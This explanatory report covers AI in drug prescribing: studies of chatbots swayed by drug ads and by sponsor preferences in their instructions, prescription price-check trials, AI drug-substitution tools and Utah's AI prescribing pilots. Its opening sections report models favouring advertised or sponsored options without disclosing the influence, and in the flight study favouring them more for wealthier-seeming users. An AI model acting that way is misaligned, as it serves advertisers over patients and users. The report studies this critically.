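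*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 clinical cases written by physicians, each with a fixed set of treatment choices. The models received each case either alone or directly after a real, clearly labeled drug ad, with everything else unchanged. Across 258,559 responses, they chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the ad and 47.6% with it.

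The ad's effect varied widely between models. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French summary of the study, the ad raised the advertised drug's share of suggestions by more than 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's. It had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models in the test (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6). The test covered 12 models and 33 cases, or nearly 400 possible pairings. In four of these, two of them involving dapagliflozin for heart failure, the advertised drug's share rose from 0% to 100%.

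The ads shifted the choice between acceptable options but did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or clearly inferior drugs. This is reassuring about safety, but formulary committees also choose mostly between acceptable drugs, partly on price. Companies advertise patented drugs far more than generics, so the advertised option will often be more expensive. A pharmacist who checks the order for interactions and dose would find nothing wrong.

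A doctor would get little warning of the ad's influence. Only 29.9% of the free-text answers in a subset mentioned the ad, and the rate ranged from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's claims, compared with 19.4% for the other answers. The models' stated confidence did not change.

The experiment put one ad directly in the prompt and asked one question per conversation. The effect wouldn't occur if a company showed the ad next to the answer without passing it to the model. The experiment didn't measure prescriptions or costs, so the link to spending is an inference.

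### Advertising in the tools that doctors use

Patients who use general chatbots probably see few prescription drug ads so far. *Pharma in Google AI Mode*, a report by the search advertising tracker Adthena, covers 50,000 US ad placements that the company collected in Google's AI search in August. None came from a major drug manufacturer or a leading prescription brand.

Some doctors' tools, by contrast, depend on advertising. In a *JAMA* viewpoint, Nina Singh and Michelle Mello are concerned more with how ads affect the reader than with how they affect the model. Ads can influence clinicians, especially when they see many of them and when an ad appears next to an answer on a related question. A doctor who asks about heart failure can be shown an ad for a heart failure drug while deciding on treatment, which isn't possible on a journal page.

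Singh and Mello also give the argument for advertising. It lets clinicians use a tool for free when their employer doesn't pay for a subscription, and those clinicians may otherwise have nothing as good. They want a clear separation between ads and answers, plain labels, strict limits on targeting ads by the question asked, and oversight from health systems and professional bodies, but they don't call for a ban.

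EBSCO, which sells a competing reference tool, compares this with older arguments about drug companies paying for doctors' courses. It quotes a criticism from about 20 years ago that ads in medical journals teach physicians to prescribe the newest and most expensive drugs. EBSCO overstates the change when it says such practices have ended, since journals still run drug ads.

The separation that Singh and Mello want would not catch a preference written into the model's instructions. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such preferences with flights. The instructions suggested but did not require that models favor certain airlines, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as an equivalent one. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models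 recommended it to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor.

A model may be more careful when recommending drugs than flights because health is at stake. But a hospital that wants an AI tool to follow its formulary would use the same method, a line in the tool's instructions listing which products to prefer. A vendor with a deal with a manufacturer could add a similar line, and the doctor would not see either one.

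Users can apparently counter this effect with a short request for a comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight experiments on 12 models and found that such a request removed the preference for sponsored options in all of them, except where the sponsored product was harmful. However, the models in the flight test were given the real fares. A doctor who asks for a table of drugs and prices will get prices from the model's training text, unless the tool is connected to the hospital's own prices.

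## Showing prescribers the patient's price at NYU Langone

An AI tool connected to a hospital's own prices would still lack the price a patient pays for a drug after she goes home. Her pharmacy benefit manager (PBM) has that figure because it applies her plan's rules to every claim. Many prescribing systems can now request it through a real-time prescription benefit check while the doctor is writing the order. NYU Langone Health, a large health system in New York, tested one of these checks in a randomized trial in 2021.

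### How a price check works

Surescripts, the largest electronic prescribing network in the United States, developed the tool with Epic, which makes NYU Langone's record system. A check has five steps:

1. The doctor chooses a drug, an amount and a pharmacy.
2. The record system sends the order and the patient's insurance details to her PBM.
3. The PBM applies her plan's formulary, charges and deductible, and returns her price, any restrictions and cheaper alternatives.
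4. If the saving is large enough, the doctor sees an alert with the price and up to three alternatives.
5. The doctor keeps the original order or picks an alternative.

An alternative can be a different drug, a longer supply of the same drug or a mail-order pharmacy, as Ying, Padmanabhan and colleagues explain in *Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tool Availability and Prescription Medication Fill Rates* (2026).

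Before these checks, doctors' software relied on formulary files, which insurers publish and software companies load in batches. According to a Medicare rule in the Federal Register (2024), a formulary file describes a whole plan, while a price check covers one patient. The difference matters for the woman with *C. difficile* who went home with seven days of fidaxomicin still to take. At the invented price of $230 a tablet, her 14 tablets cost $3,220. If her plan requires prior authorization for fidaxomicin and charges 30% of the price once she has met her deductible, of which $500 remains, she would owe $500 plus 30% of the other $2,720, or $1,316. She would pay the full $42 for seven days of vancomycin capsules because it falls within her remaining deductible.

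| What the doctor has | Fidaxomicin | Vancomycin capsules |
|---|---|---|
| A language model without coverage data | Preferred in US guidelines | Acceptable alternative |
| The plan's formulary file | High tier, patient pays 30%, prior authorization | Low tier, no restrictions |
| A price check for this patient | $1,316, prior authorization | $42 |

A doctor who had only the file might estimate the patient's share of the fidaxomicin price at 30%, or $966, which would be $350 too low.

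The price check uses no AI. It looks up the plan's terms and does some arithmetic. No language model could work out the $1,316 from medical text, because the amount depends on what this woman has already paid this year. A developer could run a model's suggestion through the same check before the doctor sees it, but only if the tool is inside the prescribing system. A chatbot in another browser window has neither her insurance details nor a connection to her PBM.

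### What happened to prices

The NYU team randomly assigned whole practices, 97 to see the alerts and 99 not to. The software ran the same checks in both groups, but in the control practices the team set the required saving so high that no alert appeared. This let the team compare orders that triggered an alert with orders that would have triggered one. An order qualified if it would cost the patient at least $5 and an alternative would save the patient at least 10 cents a day.

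Desai, Chen and colleagues reported the first results in 2022 in *Effects of real-time prescription benefit recommendations on patient out-of-pocket costs*. From January 13 to July 31, 2021, doctors in the trial wrote 867,757 outpatient prescriptions, and 36,419 of them (4.2%) had a cheaper alternative. For those 36,419 prescriptions, a 30-day supply cost patients an average of $39.90 in the practices with alerts and $67.80 in the others.

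That is a gap of 41%, but after adjustment for differences between the groups, the estimated effect of the alerts was a fall of 11.2% (confidence interval 6.4% to 15.7%). Much of the raw gap probably arose because the two groups had different mixes of specialists. In the team's later and larger dataset, rheumatologists, who often prescribe expensive drugs, placed 1,486 of the orders in the control group and 137 in the group with alerts. NYU RapidRCT Lab's *Prescriptions*, a one-page summary of the trial, draws the $39.90 and $67.80 as two bars but labels the difference with the adjusted 11.2% instead of the raw 41%.

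The saving was much larger in expensive drug classes, at 38.9% (28.7% to 47.6%). Some of the saving came from more orders going to mail-order pharmacies, 9.6% with the alerts and 7.6% without.

An editorial accompanying the paper raised several doubts, which I.M. Matters' *Research looks at out-of-pocket prescription costs* (2022) summarizes. One was that pharmacists might have switched patients to cheaper products anyway. This is probably a minor problem, because the record system already selects the generic version unless the doctor overrides it, so little of the saving can have come from replacing brands with generics.

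A more serious limitation is that the trial did not report how many orders doctors changed because of an alert, so it is hard to tell whether a few doctors made large savings or many made small ones. The trial's public registration (Desai and Horwitz, 2021) listed a similar measure, whether the doctor prescribed the lowest-cost option, as a secondary outcome. But the 2022 abstract gives only mail-order use and 90-day supplies as secondary outcomes.

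The editorial also pointed out that the trial priced the drugs that doctors ordered, whether or not patients ever collected them.

### Whether patients collected their drugs

In August 2026 Ying and colleagues published a post hoc analysis that addresses this last doubt. The team chose the outcome, which is not in the registration, after the trial had started. They extended the period to the end of 2021 to get more data, while the practices remained in their assigned groups. The sample was 38,289 orders that qualified for an alert and came from patients whose pharmacy records the team could see.

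Patients filled 55% of the orders in practices with alerts and 54% in practices without them. The adjusted difference was 1.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.3 to 3.7, so the alerts had no clear effect overall. The team then split the drug classes into four groups by what patients paid on average.

| Average patient cost for 30 days | Orders | Filled, with alerts | Filled, without alerts | Adjusted difference in points |
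|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $120.83 | 1,814 | 49% | 33% | 14.5 (8.4 to 20.6) |
| $50.11 to $120.83 | 6,798 | 47% | 46% | 2.8 (−1.1 to 6.7) |
| $22.60 to $50.10 | 10,924 | 52% | 54% | 0.5 (−2.8 to 3.8) |
| Under $22.60 | 18,753 | 59% | 61% | −0.6 (−3.9 to 2.7) |

The pattern makes sense because taking 39% off a $150 prescription saves about $58, which could decide whether a patient fills it, while saving a few dollars on a $20 prescription rarely would. The most expensive group included HIV drugs, migraine drugs and some antibiotics, and leaving some of these prescriptions unfilled can do serious harm.

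But this group makes up only 4.7% of the sample, so a 14.5-point gain in its fill rate raises the overall rate by 0.7 points. If the practices with alerts placed the same share of this group's orders as of all orders in the sample, about 1,100 of the group's orders came with an alert, and patients filled roughly 160 more prescriptions over almost a year.

The largest effect was for these expensive drugs among patients in the lowest-income quarter of zip codes. They filled 27% of the orders without alerts and 49% with them, an adjusted gain of 30.3 points (19.5 to 41.1). In the highest-income quarter the gain was 1.0 point (−10.2 to 12.2). The cutoff for the lowest-income quarter was a median household income of $75,340, which is around the national median, so many of these patients lived in ordinary neighborhoods by US standards. Ying and colleagues suggest that the effect could be as large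 or larger in poorer parts of the country.

The researchers call the subgroup results exploratory, because testing many subgroups eventually produces an effect by chance. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the 14.5 points, since even the bottom of the range is 8.4. Differences between the practices are a bigger worry. Cardiologists placed 5,554 orders in the group with alerts and 1,265 in the other, and mental health clinicians placed 1,765 and 123. With only 1,814 expensive orders, a few specialist practices could have strongly influenced the result. The team adjusted for specialty, but in the lowest-income quarter the adjustment increased the gain from 22 points to 30.3, so the size depends heavily on the statistical model. I would trust the direction of that result much more than the number.

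Among orders that did not qualify for an alert, fill rates did not differ significantly between the groups, which supports the view that the alerts caused the gain. The result also barely changed when the team matched orders to pharmacy records in stricter ways. Those records came from Surescripts, which also supplies the tool, and they don't cover every pharmacy. The true fill rates are therefore probably higher than 55% and 54%, but the missing records should affect both groups about equally.

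Evidence from outside the trial is mixed. Surescripts found that patients nationwide picked up 73.3% of prescriptions that had gone through its price check in May 2022, and 70.1% of the rest. The 3.2-point difference is within the trial's range for all orders, but it is weak evidence that the checks help, because doctors who use them may differ from those who don't. *Prescription Use and Spending After the Introduction of a Real-Time Prescription Benefit* (2025) compared Medicare patients whose doctors' practices had such a tool with patients whose doctors did not, using records from 2018 to 2020. Drug Topics, a trade magazine, reported that the tool didn't bring patients or the insurer the expected benefits in the first year.

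### Why most orders produce no alert

Doctors in the NYU network placed 1,386,577 outpatient orders during the longer trial period. The software could not link the patient or the PBM to benefit data for 22.1% of them, and another 66.3% had no cheaper alternative. About 7% more did not qualify for other reasons, probably in most cases because the price or the saving was below the threshold. The remaining 60,041 orders, or one in 23, qualified for an alert.

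Alerting on only one order in 23 adds little to alert fatigue but limits what the tool can achieve. The 22.1% is partly fixable, because it depends on which PBMs and patients the network can identify. The 66.3% is harder to interpret. Many of those patients were surely getting a cheap generic already, and some drugs have no real substitute. But Ying and colleagues found that PBMs varied substantially in whether they offered an alternative for a given drug, so a different PBM might have offered some of these patients a cheaper option.

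### Who picks the alternatives

The PBM decides which drugs count as equivalent and which of them the doctor sees. It has the patient's claims but not her chart. Vancomycin is a reasonable substitute for fidaxomicin in a first *C. difficile* infection, but a poor one for the 79-year-old woman with her third. The alert would look the same in both cases, so the doctor has to notice the difference.

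The PBM's own income can also affect the list. A PBM that keeps part of each manufacturer's rebate earns more from a drug with a high list price and a large rebate than from a cheap drug with no rebate. In the earlier invented example, drug A had a list price of $500, a $200 rebate and a $40 charge to the patient. Suppose the PBM keeps $20 of that rebate, and a doctor orders drug C, which is equally good but has a list price of $280, no rebate and a higher tier.

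| Per month | Drug C, which the doctor ordered | Drug A, which the alert suggests |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $280 | $500 |
| Patient pays | $90 | $40 |
| Insurer pays, after its share of the rebate | $190 | $280 |
| PBM keeps | $0 | $20 |

The alert is correct, and the patient saves $50. The insurer pays $90 more, which she and everyone else in the plan will eventually pay for through premiums. A patient who has not met her deductible would instead pay less for drug C, at $280 compared with $500 for drug A. An alert could save her $220, but only if the PBM lists drug C as an equivalent, and the PBM has a small financial reason not to.

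The NYU trial measured only what patients paid, so it can't show whether the alerts raised insurers' costs. Many PBMs pass most of their rebates on to insurers, which weakens the PBMs' incentive to favor drugs with high rebates.

*Physician and Patient Adjustment to Reference Pricing for Drugs* followed employers whose plans based their payments on the cheapest drug in each class. Doctors increasingly prescribed the cheapest drugs, but patients' costs jumped at first, presumably because doctors and patients took time to adjust. A price check is meant to shorten that delay. Partway through the study, the trust that ran the plans switched PBMs, and drug prices fell because the new company had negotiated different terms with manufacturers.

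US regulators are starting to act on PBMs' pay. From 2027, PBMs must disclose their fees and compensation to employers that pay their workers' drug claims themselves (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Labor Department finalizes sweeping PBM disclosure rule*). In October 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, proposed flat-fee limits for PBMs (Casolo, 2026, *CMS proposes public scores for Medicare Advantage provider directories*). A PBM on a flat fee would gain nothing from a higher list price. Most of the proposal would take effect in 2028 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *CMS proposes rule to clean up MA provider directories*), but neither measure would show a drug's rebate on the doctor's screen.

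### When the obstacle is paperwork

A price can also mislead because insurers increasingly control expensive drugs in other ways. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a study of the costliest brand-name drugs without generic competitors from 2011 to 2019. The share on nonpreferred tiers, where patients pay more, declined, while the share with administrative restrictions such as prior authorization rose sharply, more than doubling in commercial plans. Patients therefore paid less for covered drugs but probably waited longer to get them.

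Restrictions rose most steeply in Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes. Medicaid plans generally can't refuse to cover a drug or charge patients much for it, but they can use restrictions to delay access. In Medicare, too, restrictions were much more common in the drug classes that plans must cover. The data end in 2019, before Medicare plans had to support price checks, so recent restrictions may differ.

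These restrictions change what doctors prescribe. Liu, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Macular Degeneration Drug Prescribing Patterns After Step Therapy Introduction in Medicare Advantage*, studied plans that began requiring patients to try a preferred eye drug first. The predicted chance that a patient would start on that drug rose from 61% to 70%. The effect was modest partly because most patients were already starting on it.

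If a drug needs prior authorization, a check that shows only its $40 price leaves out the main problem. In the NYU trial, alerts appeared only when a cheaper option existed. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's tool alerts doctors when they could save the patient money or when a drug needs prior authorization, according to Fitts, Teare and Nelson (2024), in *Price transparency at the point of prescribing with real-time prescription benefits*.

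CMS's *Proposal To Support National Council for Prescription Drug Programs Standards* sets out the electronic process that should follow. The doctor's software requests the payer's requirements, the doctor sends the information, and the payer approves, refuses or asks for more. A refusal can be appealed, and the prescription goes to the pharmacy only after approval. A doctor who learns of the requirement while the patient is still in the room can choose another drug, which is usually much quicker than finding out from a pharmacist two days later.

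### What US rules require

| Date | Who must act | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Medicare drug plans | Support at least one price check that works with at least one prescribing or record system |
| January 2023 | Medicare drug plans | Give patients a tool to compare their own prices |
| January 2027 | Medicare drug plans | Use a common technical standard for doctors' price checks |
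| October 2027 (proposed) | Medicaid, children's coverage and federal exchange plans | Support price checks, formulary files and electronic prior authorization for drugs |
| January 2028 | Developers of certified electronic prescribing software | Include a price check |

The first requirement was weak because a plan could meet it with a tool that worked in only one record system, so doctors using other systems would see no prices from that plan. No industry standard existed at the time, and the 2027 standard should make it easier for any plan to exchange data with any record system. CMS (2021) announced the patient tool as a way to compare similar drugs under one's own plan, but the patient still has to raise the cheaper option with the doctor.

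The 2028 requirement comes from ASTP/ONC, the federal office that certifies health record software. Its *HTI-4 Overview and Key Dates for Certification Program* explains that any product certified for electronic prescribing will also need certification for price checks. The software must show the patient's benefits and estimated cost, along with alternative products, according to an ASTP/ONC fact sheet (2025). It must also identify drugs by their RxNorm and National Drug Code numbers, so a mismatch between the codes could return the price of the wrong package.

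The October 2027 proposal is part of a broader plan that CMS published in April 2026. The plan would also add deadlines for prior authorization decisions on drugs and require a specific reason for each refusal, according to CMS's *Summary of Proposed Provisions* (2026). By August, CMS had finalized only some technical data standards from the plan, according to WEDI's *CMS-0062 Proposals in the FY2027 CMS IPPS Final Rule*. Even if CMS finalizes the rest, insurers may not be ready in time. They already face a January 1, 2027 deadline for electronic prior authorization of other services, and few were ready for it in mid-November, according to Heath's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (2026). The payers in the table do not include employer plans.

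These rules bind insurers and software makers, and no federal rule requires hospitals to switch the tool on. *Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tool Adoption Among US Hospitals* (Klebanoff, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that 67.9% of hospitals in a 2022 survey had one. About three-quarters of those tools covered all or nearly all insurers, so about half of all hospitals had a tool with broad coverage. Only 28.0% of for-profit hospitals had one, compared with 74.5% of nonprofit hospitals. Adoption was 55.0% in the counties with the lowest incomes and 69.1% in those with the highest, so the tool was least common where the NYU results suggest it would help most. Only 55.8% of hospitals answered the question, and the survey did not define the tool, so some hospitals that said yes may have had only the older formulary files.

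## Limiting AI to listed or cheaper drugs

The price checks at NYU Langone appear after the doctor has picked a drug, and the doctor decides whether to switch. Developers can also build limits into the AI. Some let it look for cheaper substitutes for the drug the doctor prescribed. Others let it choose only from a short list of approved drugs, as Utah does with an AI service that treats acne.

### EcoRxAgent's cheaper prescriptions

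EcoRxAgent, which Li and colleagues described in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, looks for substitutes. It starts from a prescription that a doctor has already written and works through five steps:

1. It retrieves candidate drugs that could replace the ones on the prescription.
2. It assembles them into alternative prescriptions.
3. It checks the alternatives for safety.
4. It compares their cost.
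5. It returns the cheaper sets that passed.

Li and colleagues ran it on 1,559 past prescriptions and calculated that its swaps would have cut costs by 14.40% to 40.14%. Even the lower figure is above the 11.2% that the NYU alerts actually took off patients' bills, but the patients in Li's study had already received the original drugs, so no doctor or patient had to accept a swap. If doctors accepted only a quarter of the swaps, and those saved a typical amount, the saving would be between 3.6% and 10%.

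Doctors would have good reasons to refuse some of these switches. Suppose a patient takes rosuvastatin because simvastatin gave her muscle pain five years ago, but her doctor never recorded the reason. A test on past records would count switching her back to simvastatin as a safe saving. In practice, the pain might return and she might stop taking statins altogether, which would cost even less but leave her untreated.

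The saving also depends on how the cheaper set is judged equivalent to the original. The strictest way is to show pharmacists both versions without telling them which is the doctor's, and ask whether either would be wrong for this patient. A looser way is to accept any drug from the same class. The looser rule finds more savings, so percentages from two systems are hard to compare unless both used the same rule. A hospital considering buying EcoRxAgent could have its own pharmacists judge a few hundred of its proposals. In a test of about 1,550 patients, if 2% of the proposals were unsuitable, that would be 31 patients.

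Results in live use can be quite different from those in a retrospective test. *A health economic evaluation of an artificial intelligence assisted prescription review system* followed a Chinese system that checks prescriptions for errors rather than looking for savings. From March to June, inappropriate prescriptions fell from 18,527 a month to 11,564, and their drug cost fell from 1.9 million yuan to 1.6 million. The number fell by 38% but the cost by only 16%, which suggests that the system mostly eliminated cheap prescriptions.

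The system cost 2.40 yuan per prescription to run. The study reports a 6.0% decrease in the proportion of inappropriate prescriptions. If that means six percentage points and the total number of prescriptions stayed steady, the system reviewed about 116,000 prescriptions a month at a cost of roughly 279,000 yuan, nearly the whole 300,000 yuan saving. The true saving would be smaller still, because a corrected prescription usually still contains drugs that cost money. The study also only compares prescribing before and after, and there may be fewer infections to treat in June than in March. Fewer bad prescriptions may be worth that price, but the system probably didn't save enough on drugs to cover its own cost.

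### A cheaper swap that creates a new danger

A hypothetical 66-year-old woman takes 5 milligrams of rosuvastatin a day for her cholesterol and has just started two weeks of clarithromycin. The antibiotic barely affects rosuvastatin, so her prescription is fine. Simvastatin at 40 milligrams lowers cholesterol about as much and, at hypothetical prices, costs $5 a month instead of $14. If a program checked only her original prescription and then switched her to simvastatin, she would be taking a combination that rule-based alerts are meant to stop, and her exposure to simvastatin would be about ten times the usual level.

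Checking only the new drug would not catch this, because simvastatin suits her age, kidneys and diagnosis. The program has to compare it with everything else she takes.

A program can check each of two swaps and still get it wrong. Suppose her doctor had prescribed azithromycin with the rosuvastatin, she has no heart rhythm problem, and clarithromycin is the cheaper antibiotic.

| Prescription | Cost for the first month (invented) | Safe together? |
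|---|---|---|
| Azithromycin and rosuvastatin, as written | $30 | Yes |
| Clarithromycin and rosuvastatin | $24 | Yes |
| Azithromycin and simvastatin | $21 | Yes |
| Clarithromycin and simvastatin | $15 | No |

Each swap passes when the program tests it against the original prescription. If the program then makes both swaps, it produces the only dangerous combination in the table and reports the largest saving, 50%. The correct answer saves 30%. A system that checks safety badly can therefore appear to save more than one that checks it well, which is another reason to report a pharmacist's verdict with any percentage saved.

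A program can check every version of a prescription for interactions without much computing. If each of five drugs has four options, there are 1,024 possible versions but only 160 different drug pairs. The program can look up each pair once in a drug knowledge base and reject every version that contains a harmful pair. Asking a language model to read all 1,024 lists would be slower, and the model would probably reject many harmless ones, since models have often raised false alarms.

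Doses have to go through the same check. If the woman also takes amlodipine, the label limits her to 20 milligrams of simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol a little less than the rosuvastatin she takes now. A program that converts doses by a fixed table would set the dose at 40. She may also have rosuvastatin left at home, and she could take both statins unless someone tells her that the new tablets replace the old ones.

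The safety check therefore has to run on the complete prescription, and again after any change. EcoRxAgent assembles its alternatives before it checks them, so it can check each complete prescription. If the doctor then edits a proposal or accepts only part of it, the ordering software has to repeat the check.

Even a correct check covers only the drugs she takes today. If she switches to simvastatin in the summer and is prescribed clarithromycin for a chest infection in the winter, the interaction comes up again as an alert to a different doctor, who may override it. Rosuvastatin would avoid this interaction for $9 a month.

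### Filtering before or after the choice

A developer can give the model only the drugs on a hospital's or insurer's list to choose from, or check its choice against the list afterward.

If the system removes unlisted drugs before the model makes suggestions, the pharmacy can fill every suggestion, and one safety check is enough because no substitution follows. But the doctor isn't told about drugs the list leaves out, such as fidaxomicin for the 79-year-old with her third *C. difficile* infection. A model that has to pick a listed drug may also suggest an unsuitable one, so it needs the option to answer that nothing on the list is suitable.

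Ordinary code that rejects any drug not on the list is much safer than putting the list in the model's instructions, because the model may not follow them. In the NHS study, for example, the model called two strengths of ramipril duplicates even though its prompt included a warning about that mistake.

Price checks filter after the doctor has chosen a drug. Fitts and colleagues report that at Vanderbilt, an alert can interrupt the doctor when she clicks to sign. Price alone triggers the alert only if an alternative saves at least 20 cents a day and more than $10 per fill. She sees both drugs and can keep the first. The weakness is that the substitution comes late, after she has thought about the patient and possibly after the interaction check has run. Vanderbilt's tool offers drugs from the same class, so it could offer simvastatin in place of rosuvastatin. If she accepts the alternative,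 the interaction check has to run on the new order before it leaves the system.

Filtering the AI's suggestions afterward is probably better for most hospital prescribing, because a few patients badly need an unlisted drug. When a mild condition has several adequate listed treatments, limiting the AI to the list from the start does very little harm.

### An AI that renews prescriptions in Utah

Utah lets companies test prescribing AI with such lists. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can waive a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. Federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

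The first pilot, run by Doctronic, went live in January 2026. Patients can have the AI renew an existing prescription for $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the list has 191 common drugs, including psychiatric drugs and birth control. The company left out all injections. The AI can't start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. It therefore can't make a dangerous swap, but it could renew simvastatin for someone halfway through a course of clarithromycin. To prevent that, the state requires it to check for interactions, allergies and new side effects at every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

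According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since corrected its first list by removing butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

Physician review has three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In the second, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and a physician reviews them soon afterward. In the third, physicians check only a random sample. The original agreement let the whole pilot leave the first phase after 250 renewals, little more than one per drug on the list. Now each group of drugs needs 250 renewals, and the state must approve its move to the second phase.

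All results from the first five months come from the first phase. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and passed 28 to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with about 66 of the 72 renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. Physicians thought about nine of the 28 referrals were overly cautious.

Doctronic reports that at least one of two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. But the second physician reviewed only cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The first physician's 91% is more useful. According to slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, which is a fair defense of the 91% figure.

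Doctronic's own physicians reviewed a small sample of renewals, judging each on what the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention an antibiotic from an urgent care clinic, the physician might not have learned of it either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses this problem and whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. The state's slides list improved record requirements and outside validation of the reported data among the changes to the pilot.

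About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as minor to moderate risk at worst, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. There was no robust evidence of benefit yet, according to the same page. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, though the state thinks its guardrails make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

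In a later pilot, Legion Health's AI renews some psychiatric drugs and must reach more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Doctronic's 91% would have failed this stricter test. But if two physicians agree with each other only about nine times in ten, an excellent system could also fail, and a company could pass by taking only the easiest cases.

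### Nolla Health's short list for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI start treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's service starts at $4.99 a month. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and in 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

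The AI may choose only from low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe tablets for acne, including isotretinoin, which causes birth defects. Fixed rules exclude anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne or a known contraindication.

This list limits the options before the app chooses a drug, and for mild acne most of the safety comes from that limit. Little of a drug applied to the skin reaches the blood, so interactions are rare, and a poor choice usually means a sore face or another month of spots. A few checks still matter. For example, the label for clindamycin gel rules it out for people who have had colitis caused by antibiotics. The 58-year-old woman who caught *C. difficile* in the hospital should therefore never receive it, but the app can withhold it only if she reports the illness.

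The list contains nothing about price or insurance. Regulators and clinicians shaped it with safety in mind, so it could include a gel that a patient's plan won't cover.

| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription beforehand | 4 weeks |
| Two | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
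| Three | No set number | A 10% sample each month, plus every escalation and side effect | None set |

The company's terms for moving up a stage are 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). The service opened on October 5, so it can't reach stage three before December 28. By early December it had run for two months, too short for results on patients' skin to mean much. Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases before the service opened, its chief medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

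The safety targets are weaker than they sound because the samples are small. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If 500 patients have no serious events, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170. Stage three's 10% sample could show that the system is getting worse, but it would miss most individual mistakes. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 were wrong, the sample would contain one of them on average, and in about one month in three it would contain none.

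Utah tried to settle who is responsible. Each prescription goes out under a human physician's license, and the company must either self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers AI errors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of service. It allows advertising to patients who use the AI if Nolla labels the ads and discloses any sponsorship. In the Mount Sinai experiment, though, clearly labeled ads still shifted what models recommended. Because the drug list is so short, an ad could do little more than move a patient from one reasonable gel to another.

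### Pharmacist oversight and access

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot and complaining that the board had heard of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that they considered a renewal a clinical decision, because someone has to reassess the dose, the side effects and any new interactions. The state refused the next day because physicians were still approving every renewal, but it later set up a working group with the board.

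Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026), at a hospital in Costa Rica, make the fullest case for pharmacist review in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*. They accept that AI has become good at questions about drugs, citing AMIE, a medical AI that beat primary care physicians on the harder questions in a test based on the US and British national formularies. But they object that a national formulary does not include an individual hospital's shortages, protocols or prices. They would let AI summarize medication histories or look for duplicates with lighter checks, and require both a pharmacist and a prescriber to approve any new treatment, dose change or therapeutic substitution. They present this as an untested proposal.

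They also warn that "human-in-the-loop" can mean anything from a quick click to a real assessment. A pharmacist needs time, the patient's information and the authority to refuse, and the pharmacists in charge should be able to halt the system. In Utah, pharmacists can send any AI renewal back to a physician at the company that issued it, through a direct line the company must provide, but they have to suspect a problem first.

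The argument for AI renewals on grounds of access starts with patients who go untreated. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting the prescription. Doctronic sells a solution to this problem, and Pavelle's 30% includes patients who can't afford their drugs, which quicker renewals won't fix. Still, a man who runs out of blood pressure tablets and can't get an appointment for six weeks is worse off than one whose AI renewal nobody double-checked. Utah's office has also heard, so far only anecdotally, that patients value a service that works at night and in several languages.

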